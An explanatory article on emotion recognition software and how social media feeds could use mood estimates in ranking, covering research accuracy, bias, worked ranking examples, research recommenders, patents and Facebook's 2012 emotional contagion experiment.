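# Emotion recognition on social media and public concern about its use to personalise feeds

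## What emotion recognition is and how a social feed is ordered

Emotion recognition is software that estimates a person's emotional state from data such as written words, a face, a voice, body signals or behaviour. Vendors also sell it as "emotion AI". Computer scientists began working on the problem in the 1990s under the name affective computing. *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022) reports that companies have since used it on social media posts to judge advertising campaigns, political parties to follow voters' feelings, and governments for security.

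Social media is an obvious place to use emotion recognition software. Users post large amounts of text, pictures and video, and platforms already decide which posts each user sees first. Platforms could also use an estimate of how someone feels to make that decision, and many people dislike the idea. It is easier to assess their concern after learning what the software estimates, how anyone could check the estimate, and how platforms order a feed.

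### Emotions, moods and two ways of coding them

Psychologists still disagree about what an emotion is, but rough definitions are enough here. An emotion is fairly short and usually about something, as when people are angry at someone or afraid of something. A mood lasts longer, for hours or days, and need not be about anything. Affect is the broadest term and covers how pleasant or unpleasant, and how calm or stirred up, a person feels during either.

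Software needs something more definite, and developers mostly take it from one of two models. The older model sorts emotions into discrete categories, typically the six proposed by the American psychologist Paul Ekman: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Ekman asked members of a preliterate community in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look in various situations, such as the death of a child. American viewers recognised many of the poses. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), psychologists widely took the results as proof that the six emotions have universal facial signals. A program built on this model returns one of its emotion labels, or a probability for each.

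The dimensional model instead places a feeling at a point in a continuous space. The usual axes are valence, from negative to positive, and arousal, from calm to excited. Anger and fear lie close together because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, while sadness is lower in arousal. Two dimensions therefore cannot easily separate rage from terror, while the categorical model has to assign a mixed state to a single category. Grill and Andalibi note that the categories are more widely used and that scholars contest both models, in part because emotions also depend on culture and on the people present.

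### One post, four questions

A program can be right about a post's tone, the emotion the person expresses, the person's actual state or the post's effect on readers, and wrong about the other three. Suppose a man whose wife died in the spring posts a photograph of his daughter's birthday cake with the caption "Best day ever, so proud of this one!" The tone of the text is positive, and sentiment analysis, which classifies tone, will get that right. The emotion he expresses, and means his friends to see, is joy, perhaps pride. His actual state is grief, or grief with an hour of real happiness in it. The effect depends on the reader. A colleague smiles, his sister-in-law cries, and a father in the middle of a custody dispute feels worse.

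Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. They asked participants separately what they had felt at the event behind each post and what the post expressed. The main emotion felt differed from the main emotion expressed in about 10% of cases on average. Participants tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added feelings they had not had. Only 2% of joyful posts covered a different main emotion, but both human readers and the researchers' software were much worse at labelling those posts. Their F1 scores, which measure correct labelling from 0 to 1, each fell from 0.58, by 0.46 for the readers and 0.45 for the software.

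That is the widower's case, or close to it, but the drop is based on a handful of posts. The 2% figure is also a poor guide to how often people hide distress online, because Bagdon and colleagues asked participants to recall an event that had stirred an emotion and that they had then posted about. Posts collected this way would seldom include a cheerful one about a cake by someone grieving over something else.

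Researchers have studied effects on readers less. Earlier work on blogs, which *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) summarises, found that positive emotions in readers tend to go with positive emotions in writers. This is plausible, but it doesn't help with the sister-in-law's case. A mood-responsive feed, meaning one whose ranking uses an estimate of the user's current or future emotional state, would need to know the user's state and how each candidate post would affect them, rather than the post's tone, which is the easiest of the four to compute.

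### What a platform has to go on

People give platforms some signals deliberately, by writing posts and comments, uploading photographs and videos, recording voice messages and pressing reaction buttons, some of which show a crying or an angry face. Other signals come from how people use the app, such as how long they pause on a post, whether they play a video to the end, how fast they type, how often they delete text and what time of night it is. Users may know in general that apps record such things, but nothing on the screen shows when this happens. If a user has connected a fitness tracker, or the platform can get the data another way, the signals also include movement, body temperature and, with many trackers, heart rate.

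The widower knowingly uploaded a family photograph, but he did not offer the faces in it for measurement. Of all these signals, only his use of the reaction button and what he says outright about his feelings come close to a deliberate report of emotion. Even a button press is partly a matter of manners, as he may put a heart under a message of condolence to avoid being rude.

### Whose answer counts as right

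To train and test a program, developers need examples with the right answers attached. They call these answers the ground truth. The two practical ways to get them for emotions are to ask the person, or to ask observers what the person seems to feel. Observers are cheaper because paid strangers can label thousands of posts without the writers' help. Many early sentiment tools counted positive and negative words using lists that readers had scored. *Sentiment Perception of Readers and Writers in Emoji use* (2017) points out that using those lists to estimate a writer's feelings assumes that readers and writers see the text alike.

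Outsiders often misjudge the emotions that writers attach to their own posts. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues gathered 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who labelled their own posts from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers and five large language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement with the writers' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than other strangers, and the language models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, did better than both. Outsiders did badly on a post introducing a pet dove, which its writer had labelled as love, excitement and optimism. Other writers used emotional language but labelled their posts "neutral".

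Li and colleagues treat the labels that writers gave their posts as a record of private states, but their survey asked which emotions the post expressed. They therefore measured the gap between expressed and perceived emotion. The gap between perceived emotion and what the writers felt could be larger.

Adding more readers does little to solve this problem. In the study by Bagdon and colleagues, readers agreed with one another (F1 of 0.57) more than with the author (0.47), and taking a majority vote of three readers raised agreement with the author only to 0.48. Readers did much better when they understood what had happened. The score was 0.61 where their account of the event came closest to the author's, and 0.34 in the quarter of cases with the poorest match. A friend who was at the funeral reads the birthday post differently from a stranger, and a platform may or may not have the information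 that the friend has.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' labels of podcast speech, then tested them on recorded monologues whose speakers had rated themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the audio model's arousal estimates scored 0.48 against observers and 0.03 against the speakers. Agreement with the speakers on valence was higher, at around 0.3 for most models. It rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally, although a language model judged what mattered.

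Self-report also has weaknesses. People may not know how they feel, may lack the words or may prefer not to say, and their answers depend on when they are asked. El-Tawil and colleagues used a second collection in which actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings. The actors' ratings were much closer to the observers' than those of the monologue speakers, who had rated themselves on the spot. The researchers attribute this to timing, but it may also matter that one group was acting.

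A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know whose answers were treated as correct. A product that matches observers nine times in ten can predict how people look or sound to others. That is enough for some purposes, but the product would still label the widower "happy" because he seems happy to others.

### The dispute over faces

The dispute has been most intense over faces, where companies have made the strongest claims. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for the belief that a scowl reveals anger and a smile happiness. Software that relies on this belief, they explain, makes a reverse inference, guessing the cause from the movement. To infer anger from a scowl, it needs p[anger | scowl], the probability of anger given a scowl. They set four conditions for trusting such an inference. Angry people must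 scowl reliably, people who are not angry must rarely scowl, both patterns must hold across studies and populations, and there must be good grounds for believing that the person really was angry.

The evidence fell short on all of them. The review draws on an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, which found the expected facial expression in about 19% of emotional episodes on average. Most studies did not report how often the same expression appeared without the emotion. In field studies of judo winners, 8 of 55 in one group and 25 of 119 in another produced the smile that textbooks treat as the mark of real happiness. Contact with an audience predicted this smile better than reported happiness did.

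An example with invented numbers shows why the second condition matters so much. Suppose someone is angry in 5 moments out of 100 and scowls in one of those five, which is roughly the rate in the studies. Suppose they also scowl in two of the other 95 moments, while concentrating or facing the sun. Only one of the three scowls means anger, so software that detected every scowl perfectly and treated each as anger would be wrong two times in three.

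Barrett and colleagues also doubt that any instrument can objectively determine what emotion a person feels. Pooled results from hundreds of experiments show no bodily pattern that distinguishes one emotion from the others; in anger, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay level. Every study therefore relies at some point on human judgement, and researchers often describe agreement between judges as "accuracy". Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, and that context may make a facial movement informative, but they object to inferring emotion from the movement alone.

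Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions* (2019). They agreed that six emotions, each with a standard facial expression, capture only a fraction of emotional life, and argued that testing only those six therefore can't show how much faces reveal. In their view, people distinguish dozens of emotions and express them through face, body and voice together, so researchers should use machine learning to map this wider range before drawing conclusions.

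Cowen and Keltner, with colleagues at Google, then applied a neural network to six million videos from 144 countries. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021) reports that links between expressions and situations such as weddings or sporting events were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. This doesn't show what the people in the videos felt, as Cowen acknowledged to Scientific American in *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*: "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements".

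A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos and also asked the viewers what they felt. Across many viewers, average facial expressions predicted average reported feelings well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. The researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, and several of the researchers work at Hume AI, which builds emotion-aware software.

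A feed depends on the result for each individual user, whereas a studio testing whether a trailer makes audiences laugh can average over a crowd. The feed's user is usually alone and has not been asked to be expressive. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes a comparable situation. As a pedestrian crossed in front of the vehicle, the software correctly labelled riders' visible expressions, mostly as neutral, but did not detect that they felt unsafe. A feed might well provoke jealousy, envy or regret, which appear to lack a distinctive expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026). Barrett and colleagues have the stronger argument on this narrow point, and their opponents' own data support them.

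### How a feed gets its order

Platforms do not need to settle any of this for ordinary feed ranking, which scores and orders posts to decide what a user sees first. Their systems differ in detail and change often, but a common design has four steps that run when someone opens the app.

1. The system gathers candidates: recent posts from friends, groups and followed accounts, plus posts from strangers that it judges likely to interest this user.
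2. For each candidate, a trained model predicts the user's actions, such as the probability of a like, a comment, a share, a long pause or a tap on "hide". The first four are forms of engagement, the measured reactions that ranking systems predict.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results.
4. It puts the posts in order of score, usually after some further rules, for instance against showing the same author five times running.

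The widower from the earlier example is now a reader, and the feed has two posts to rank for him. In this example, with invented figures, a like counts 1, a comment 10 and a hide −20. A post from a bereavement group has a 10% chance of a like, an 8% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a hide, so it scores 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.7. A friend's holiday photograph has chances of 40%, 2% and 0.5%, so it scores 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the bereavement post goes first. If the company halves the weight on comments, the scores become 0.3 and 0.4, and the photograph goes first. The company could make this change without anyone thinking about emotion, yet it would alter the emotional content of what he sees that evening.

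No term in that sum is called "sadness", but the 8% is based on data showing that this account pauses on posts about illness and loss, mostly after midnight, and that accounts with similar histories go on to comment on them. Training turns these patterns into a numerical profile of the user, and part of that profile can stand in for grief even though no one has labelled it.

The engagement model also avoids the ground-truth problem. Nobody can be sure what the widower felt, but the platform records whether he commented, and every evening's scrolling adds new examples with known answers. A platform could therefore truthfully say that it runs no emotion recognition, even though its feed responds to his emotions. The record doesn't show why he behaved as he did. He may linger on posts about loss because they comfort him or because he cannot look away, and the system logs the same number of seconds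 for both.

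## How a mood-responsive feed could work

The engagement ranker in the earlier example responded to the widower's grief through patterns that nobody had named. A mood-responsive feed would explicitly estimate his mood as a number and use it to reorder the posts he sees. The design below combines steps from published research systems and does not describe any particular platform. The figures for the widower are invented.

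### From a post to a probability

At half past midnight, the widower posts a photograph of his daughter's birthday cake. The system collects the caption, the picture, the time and his behaviour that evening, which includes long pauses on two posts about bereavement and a comment he typed and then deleted.

A separate model classifies each kind of signal. Given the text "Best day ever", the text model estimates a 10% chance that the user is sad. The image model detects two smiling faces and also gives a low estimate. The behaviour model, trained on sessions in which other users had reported their mood, estimates a 90% chance that the user is sad.

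The system must now combine three conflicting answers. It can average them, giving most weight to the model that did best in past tests. With weights of 0.7 for behaviour, 0.2 for text and 0.1 for the image, the result is 0.66. Alternatively, the developers can join all the underlying measurements into one list of numbers and train a single model on it. That model might learn that a cheerful caption counts for less after midnight. Hu (2026) used this second method on written text, with a small neural network that takes in a numerical summary of each text's meaning, counts of certain types of word, the text's similarity to some example sentences, and a set of numbers learned for each writer.

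The system compares the score of 0.66 with the widower's own baseline, because someone who shares gloomy songs every night might score 0.66 on a good day. His average over the past year is 0.35, so tonight is unusual for him, and another model converts the difference into a 79% probability that he is sad.

*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a person's baseline can improve predictions of their mood. SemEval is an annual contest in which research teams test their software on the same texts. For this task, American service workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" in short essays or lists of words, and rated their own valence from 0 to 4 and arousal from 0 to 2. One person wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and chose a valence of 2, the middle of the scale. A language model given this person's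 earlier answers also predicted 2, while the same model given other people's answers predicted 4. Over the whole development set, personal examples cut the average valence error from 0.69 to 0.59 points, but the correlation with the self-ratings barely changed (0.65 against 0.63). Personal examples seem to help the model estimate a person's usual valence more than they help it track changes from that level.

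The choice of baseline period also matters. If the system compares the widower with his last three months, all since the funeral, it will treat grief as his normal state and report that nothing is wrong. A baseline of several years would avoid this, but it would also include times when his life was quite different.

The next step is smoothing, which limits the effect of one unusual evening on the estimate. A simple method adds a quarter of today's reading to three quarters of yesterday's estimate. If today's reading is 0.79 and yesterday's estimate was 0.67, today's estimate is 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.70. Smoothing also makes the estimate slower to reflect real changes. If he gets wonderful news and his daily readings drop to 0.10, the estimate will take four more readings to fall below 0.30. That delay may be tolerable for tracking a mood, but it makes the method useless for tracking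 an emotion that has passed by the time he puts the phone down.

Finally, the system passes the ranker a probability, p = 0.70, with a range of plausible values, perhaps 0.45 to 0.85. Research systems often use their uncertainty. *Emotion Alignment* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and Kasaei, 2025) describes a classifier for Persian posts on X that keeps its initial answer when its confidence is at least 80%, and otherwise checks for telltale keywords before deciding.

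The number that reaches the ranker is itself emotional data, but developers have paid little attention to protecting it. Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025), in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, reviewed 62 papers proposing technical privacy protections. In 39 of them, researchers treated the input, such as a face or a voice, as sensitive, but far fewer treated the inferred emotion that way.

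A feed that planned ahead would need to predict a user's state as well as detect it, and text seems to help little with prediction. In a second part of the SemEval task, teams forecast how each worker's next self-rating would differ from the last. A simple formula using only the previous rating reached a correlation of 0.62 for valence, while the organisers' version that also used the text reached 0.43. The best overall system, by Hryhoryeva and colleagues, did not use the text and reached 0.68 using recent ratings and what it had learned about each person.

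These forecasts are less impressive than they sound. A person at the top of the scale can only stay there or go down, so the last rating is bound to partly predict the next change. The test also had only 46 cases. Most importantly, the best-performing method relied on people regularly reporting how they felt, so a platform would have to ask users for these reports to use it in a feed.

### Reading the text

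The early word-list tools average the scores of the words they recognise. They need little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they miss negation, sarcasm and anything the writer implies without using an emotional word. Later classifiers learned their own scores from thousands of labelled examples. Since about 2018 most have used transformers, neural networks such as BERT that represent each word by a set of numbers depending on the words around it, so "sick" in "sick of this" gets different numbers from "sick" in "that trick was sick". A large language model can label a post from written instructions and a handful of examples, without special training for the task.

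The 2026 SemEval task, which scored systems against self-report, allows a rough comparison of these methods. The organisers' baseline, a simple formula on top of BERT, reached correlations of 0.56 for valence and 0.30 for arousal, or about 0.43 on average. *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Tee, 2026) added scores from a word list to a relative of BERT and reached an average of 0.55, so word lists evidently still have some use. The entry by Hryhoryeva and colleagues used GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, and reached 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, or 0.61 on average. Its gain over the baseline was larger for arousal than for valence. Newer models may do better.

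A correlation of 0.67 means that the estimates account for a bit under half of the variation in people's ratings. Part of that comes from distinguishing generally cheerful people from generally gloomy ones, because the contest's score combines differences between people with changes within each person. A mood-responsive feed needs to detect the changes within each person. The workers were also answering a direct question about their feelings, which makes the task much easier than inferring feelings from a caption about something else, such as a cake.

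Ordinary posts produce weaker results. In the study by Li and colleagues, language models did best, but their F1 against the writers' own labels was only 0.40. Strangers from the writer's demographic group scored 0.32 and other strangers 0.28. All of them did almost perfectly on posts with plain wording such as "happy" or "thank you". A feed would therefore be more reliable for users who state their feelings than for someone like the widower.

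Many of the largest training datasets do not include people's own reports of how they felt. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), for example, supplied more than 100,000 texts in over 30 languages, taken from social media, news, speeches and other sources and labelled by fluent speakers. This is an advance for languages that earlier datasets neglected.

### Faces, voices and combinations

Face software locates the face, measures its shape or the movement of particular muscles, and then assigns an emotion to the pattern. *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication*, a 2025 study, compared such readings with what people felt. Participants watched videos of emotional faces while equipment recorded their own faces, eye movements, sweat response and brain activity, and they rated what they felt. Simple models using only the face data classified felt valence as low, medium or high with an F1 score of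 0.45 and felt arousal with a score of 0.44, where chance is about 0.33.

Combining signals brought little or no gain in this study, although it should help in principle because a voice can reveal what a face hides. Adding eye tracking and sweat response to facial data left the score for felt valence at 0.45 and raised the score for felt arousal to 0.46, still below the 0.48 from eye tracking alone. The researchers describe their models as baselines, and more careful methods might do better, but adding a second weak signal may not make up for the weakness of the first.

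Voice software uses pitch, loudness, rhythm and timbre, now usually through a network that has learned its own features from large amounts of speech. In tests by El-Tawil and colleagues, sound was the better guide to arousal and, in the recorded monologues, words were the better guide to valence, at least when observers' ratings were treated as correct. Models using transcripts of the monologues scored about 0.63 for valence against observers' ratings, roughly double their agreement with the speakers' own ratings. Agreement was close to zero when the content mattered little to the speaker, which is discouraging for use on a platform full of casual remarks.

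Elahimanesh and colleagues asked 393 friends and relatives of 105 Persian-speaking users of X how often each user had recently felt happy, sad, angry and so on in daily life. They compared the answers with the mix of emotions that software detected in each user's recent posts. The emotions detected in text were 76% similar to those the friends and relatives reported, but those detected from faces in posted images were only 29% similar. Images may have matched less well because people choose which photographs to post, and few post ones of themselves crying. The comparison covers each user's general mix of emotions over dozens of posts, so it doesn't show that the software could tell how someone felt on a single evening.

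| Study | Input | Scored against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hryhoryeva and colleagues | Answers to "How are you feeling?" | Self-report | Correlation 0.67 for valence, 0.55 for arousal |
| Li and colleagues | Social media posts | Writers' own labels of what the post expressed | F1 0.40 for language models |
| Elahimanesh and colleagues | Persian posts | Observers (two of the researchers) | 74% accuracy over five categories |
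| El-Tawil and colleagues | Sound of podcast speech | Observers | Agreement 0.60 for valence, 0.65 for arousal |
| El-Tawil and colleagues | Transcripts of monologues | Self-report | Agreement about 0.31 for valence |
| *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* | Face | Self-report | F1 0.45 for valence, 0.44 for arousal |

The rows use different measures, so they cannot be ranked against each other. They suggest that current software can detect something about how people feel, and more when people talk about their feelings, but not enough to be confident about how one user feels on a given night.

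### Whose emotions it gets wrong

Average figures can hide large differences between groups. Chowdhary and colleagues cite research that found emotion recognition biased by gender, race, age and disability. In 2018, Lauren Rhue of Wake Forest University tested two commercial emotion recognition products on photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's product rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its emotion feature.

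Such errors can arise when the training data includes few people from a group. The observers who labelled the data may also have misread that group's faces and slang, and the software then learns their mistakes. Li and colleagues gave language models the writer's age, gender and race. The improvement was statistically detectable but tiny, and they had too few posts from each group to work out whose emotions the models misidentified most.

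A personal baseline can remove a consistent bias. If software always rates a woman's resting face as somewhat angry, subtracting her usual score cancels the error. A baseline doesn't help if the software fails to detect changes in expression, as might happen with a user whose illness limits facial movement.

### Putting mood into the ranking

The ranker already has a predicted engagement figure for each post. A simple mood-responsive version adds one term:

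score = predicted engagement + L × p × v

Here p is the estimated probability that the user is sad, and v is the post's expected effect on mood, from −1 (likely to make the user feel much worse) to 1 (likely to make them feel much better). L is the weight the company gives to mood. When L is 0, the formula reduces to ordinary engagement ranking.

The widower's feed has three posts to order, and p = 0.7. When L = 0.5, the sum for the distressing story is 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.7 × (−0.5) = 0.425.

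| Post | Predicted engagement | v | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressing story | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.425 |
| Friend's update | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Comic clip | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The story leads when mood has no weight, the clip leads when L is 0.5, and the friend's update leads for some values in between. The formula multiplies L by p, so they affect the order only through their product. The story leads when L × p is below about 0.14, the update leads from there to 0.25, and the clip leads above that.

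An error in p therefore has the same effect as a change in L that nobody at the company approved. Suppose the software tends to overestimate sadness in one group of users, giving 0.4 when the correct value is 0.2. At L = 0.5, the distressing story drops from first place to last for those users. If the story is about a flood in their town, a ranking meant to spare them distress could make them miss news they need.

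The range around p doesn't affect the ranking unless the designers add a rule for it, because averaging the score over all plausible values of p gives the same result as using the average p. A cautious rule could use the lower end of the range. At p = 0.45, the friend's update scores 0.545 and the clip scores 0.54, so the update ranks just above the clip.

The platform knows even less about v. If the distressing story is by another bereaved father, it might comfort the widower. Changing its v from −0.5 to 0.3 raises its score at L = 0.5 to 0.705, well ahead of the other posts. To estimate v properly, the platform would have to ask users how they feel before and after reading, or vary what they see and measure the difference. A shortcut is to use the post's tone, counting sad posts as harmful and funny ones as helpful, but this would hide the other father's story from the widower, whom it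 might comfort.

L is the company's choice of how much engagement to give up for a given improvement in mood, so data cannot determine it. In this formula, sadness is also the only reason to act. A fuller version would need terms for anger, fear and loneliness, each with its own probability, effects and weight.

### The same estimate in an engagement ranker

A company that estimates a user's sadness is not obliged to use the estimate kindly. If the company sets L to 0 but gives the engagement model p as an input, the model will use p in whatever way improves its predictions.

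Suppose past data show that users open distressing stories 66% of the time when sad and 46% of the time otherwise. The predicted engagement for the story is then 0.66 × p + 0.46 × (1 − p). At p = 0.1 this is 0.48, so the friend's update, at 0.50, goes first. At p = 0.7 it is 0.60, the figure in the table, and the story goes first. The detector and its estimate are the same as before, but the estimate now pushes the distressing story up. This can happen without the engineers intending it, because the model has learned what sad users open.

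The ranking can then reinforce itself. The widower opens the story and feels worse, the next estimate rises to 0.8, and the predicted engagement of similar stories rises to 0.62. A second loop can run even if his mood stays the same. If the behaviour model counts reading sad stories as a sign of sadness, showing him more of them can raise the estimate, which then reflects the platform's choices as well as his feelings.

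Hryhoryeva and colleagues saw a mild version of such an effect when they let a language model use its own recent estimates as examples for later ones. The correlation between its estimates and self-reported valence fell from 0.647 to 0.637, which they think was probably because errors accumulated. The test didn't involve a feed that selected what people read, so it is relevant only to the second loop.

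Loops of this kind also have limits, because people get tired of a subject, hide posts or close the app, and most platforms have rules that keep one topic from filling the screen. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025), an audit of YouTube, traced recommendations through successive steps and measured the emotion in the text attached to each video. The videos became more neutral and anger declined, while the comments beneath them became less neutral. For short videos, where the analysis relied on titles and descriptions, the change came abruptly at the first recommendation. The audit measured text, not viewers' moods, so it can't rule out a loop for a particular sad user, but it is evidence against assuming that every engagement-driven system drifts towards more emotional material.

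### Recommenders that researchers have built

In *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*, Hasan and Bunescu (2025) examined 207 papers on emotion-based recommendation in music, films, news, shopping and other fields. They point out that every recommender that learns what a user likes already models an attitude, and they class systems that respond to passing emotions or longer moods separately. Such systems may match the user's emotional state, for example by playing sad songs to a sad listener, or try to change it.

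Verma, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Empathic Responding for Digital Interpersonal Emotion Regulation via Content Recommendation*, proposed an early system of the second kind for social media. The system chooses among posts that fit five ways of managing an emotion: empathic responding, distraction, avoidance, expression and relaxation.

A contextual bandit algorithm makes the choice. Its name comes from the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. At each step, the algorithm uses the context, meaning the available information about the user and the moment, to pick one option, then observes a reward. It gets no data on what the other options would have earned, so it must divide its choices between the option that looks best so far and options it has tried too rarely for a reliable estimate.

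The version that performed best adds a bonus for uncertainty to each post's expected reward and picks the post with the highest total. For an angry user, an empathic post might have an expected reward of 0.40 and a bonus of 0.02, while a relaxing post has an expected reward of 0.36 and a bonus of 0.10. The algorithm picks the relaxing post because its total is 0.46, compared with 0.42 for the empathic one. If the user ignores the relaxing post, its expected reward for similar users falls and its bonus shrinks, so the algorithm will probably pick the empathic post next time.

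Verma and colleagues trained the system on Reddit data. The dataset had about 37,500 posts and interactions according to the abstract, but 375,350 rows of user activity according to the methods section. The context included each user's communities, the emotional words in their comments, and a personality type and empathy score that the software inferred from their writing. An upvote counted as a reward of 1 and anything else as 0.

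The main weakness is the use of upvotes as the reward. An upvote signals approval, and people also upvote posts that make them furious. Although the system is described in terms of emotion regulation, it learns from a form of engagement, much like the ranker that promoted the distressing story.

The researchers evaluated it by replaying past data and checking its recommendations against posts users had already responded to. The best version reached a precision of about 0.94, meaning that users had upvoted nearly all the recommended posts that could be checked. Replay cannot show how people would react to posts they never saw, or how their behaviour would change after weeks with a different feed.

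For the survey, 20 Australian adults answered questions three times a day for a week. They reported their emotion and its strength, then chose the kind of content they would prefer from descriptions based on the five strategies. Among respondents with moderate or strong emotions, 78% preferred empathic content, compared with 43% of those with weak ones. Overall, 96% were willing to manage their emotions and open to recommendations for doing so. Because 96% of 20 is not a whole number, these percentages probably count completed questionnaires rather than people, so a few participants who responded often could have heavily influenced them. Verma and colleagues did not put the system on a live platform or measure whether anyone felt better after using it.

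A newer proposal, *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the formula above. An ordinary engagement model selects posts most of the time, but a second program takes over after three or more days of negative or neutral emotion. This program learns by trial and error to maximise engagement plus two bonuses, a weighted one for each move from a negative state to a neutral or positive one, and another for improving behaviour that seems to influence mood. The formula above scores one post at a time, whereas this program can in principle show less engaging posts one evening if that leads to a better week.

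In Jain and colleagues' simulation, the average number of negative days fell from 5.22 to 2.14, while engagement fell by about 2%. But the researchers invented all 1,000 users and all 1,000 videos. They grouped the simulated behaviour into clusters and named each cluster after an emotion, using "stressed" for much scrolling and little watching. Their emotion model's 98.3% accuracy therefore shows that one program can recover labels assigned by another, not that it can detect a person's feelings. A separate comparison in the paper found a much smaller effect. Removing the emotion bonus raised the number of negative days only from 14.98 to 15.45, and recovery became slightly faster. The researchers say they used simulated users because large real records linking emotion to engagement were not available. Platforms are best placed to create such records.

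### What patents show

Platform companies have described similar ideas in patent filings. A Facebook application published in 2015, "Techniques for emotion detection and content delivery", describes software that identifies a user's emotion, for example through a device's camera, stores it, and passes it to applications that choose content to match it. Spotify obtained a patent in 2021 for recommending music based partly on traits inferred from a listener's speech, including emotional state, gender, age and accent.

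A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if the owner has never built it. Large companies file many patents to keep their options open or to bargain with competitors. After musicians and rights groups objected to the Spotify patent, the company replied that it had never used the technology in its products and had no plans to. Outsiders could not easily check that statement. The absence of a patent would not prove much either, since a company can keep its ranking methods secret instead of patenting them.

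## Experiments that changed the emotional tone of people's feeds

In January 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of some users' feeds for a week, without telling them, and counted the emotional words they wrote. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Psychologists use the term "emotional contagion" for catching other people's feelings, often without noticing. The study caused an outcry, although the effects it measured were tiny.

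### One week on Facebook

Kramer and colleagues ran two experiments side by side from 11 to 18 January on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English, picked at random by user ID. One experiment reduced the number of positive posts in people's News Feed, Facebook's main feed, and the other reduced the number of negative posts.

A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) sorted the posts by checking them against lists of emotional words. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. A post such as "so happy until the vet rang with bad news" would presumably count as both.

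Each time someone in the first experiment opened their feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. A post left out once could still appear the next time, and it stayed on the page of the friend who posted it. Direct messages were unaffected.

Losing posts might change what people write regardless of what the posts contain, so each experiment had a control group that lost posts at random. Because 46.8% of posts were positive, the right comparison for a user who lost 10% of positive posts was someone who lost 4.68% of all posts. The equivalent figure for negative posts was 2.24%, so the two experiments needed separate controls.

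The researchers then measured the percentage of positive and negative words in people's own status updates, giving more weight to users who had lost more posts. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once, and together they wrote more than 122 million words. The changes, compared with the control groups, look like this when converted to words per thousand:

| Posts withheld | Positive words per 1,000 | Negative words per 1,000 |
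|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.0 fewer | 0.4 more |
| Negative | 0.6 more | 0.7 fewer |

The average participant who posted wrote about 200 words that week, so a drop of one positive word per thousand means that five people together wrote one fewer positive word. The two largest changes in the table each had a Cohen's d of 0.02, so the group averages differed by a fiftieth of the typical spread between people.

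People also wrote less. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as their controls, or six or seven fewer each, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 99.7% as many. Kramer and colleagues call this a withdrawal effect. A company that wants people to keep posting might care more about this drop than about which words people chose.

### Wording and feeling

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions "influence our own moods", but they measured only the emotion participants expressed and did not ask them how they felt. Their method would probably count two of the eight words in the widower's birthday caption as positive.

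The researchers had some grounds for inferring moods from words, because earlier work had found that LIWC scores correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being. But that correlation doesn't show that a change of one word in a thousand reflects a change in feeling. Tact could produce the same result, since someone whose friends seem to be having a bad week may keep quiet about a promotion without feeling any worse. The feed also gives people things to write about, so people who see fewer posts about engagements and new babies have fewer reasons to use cheerful words.

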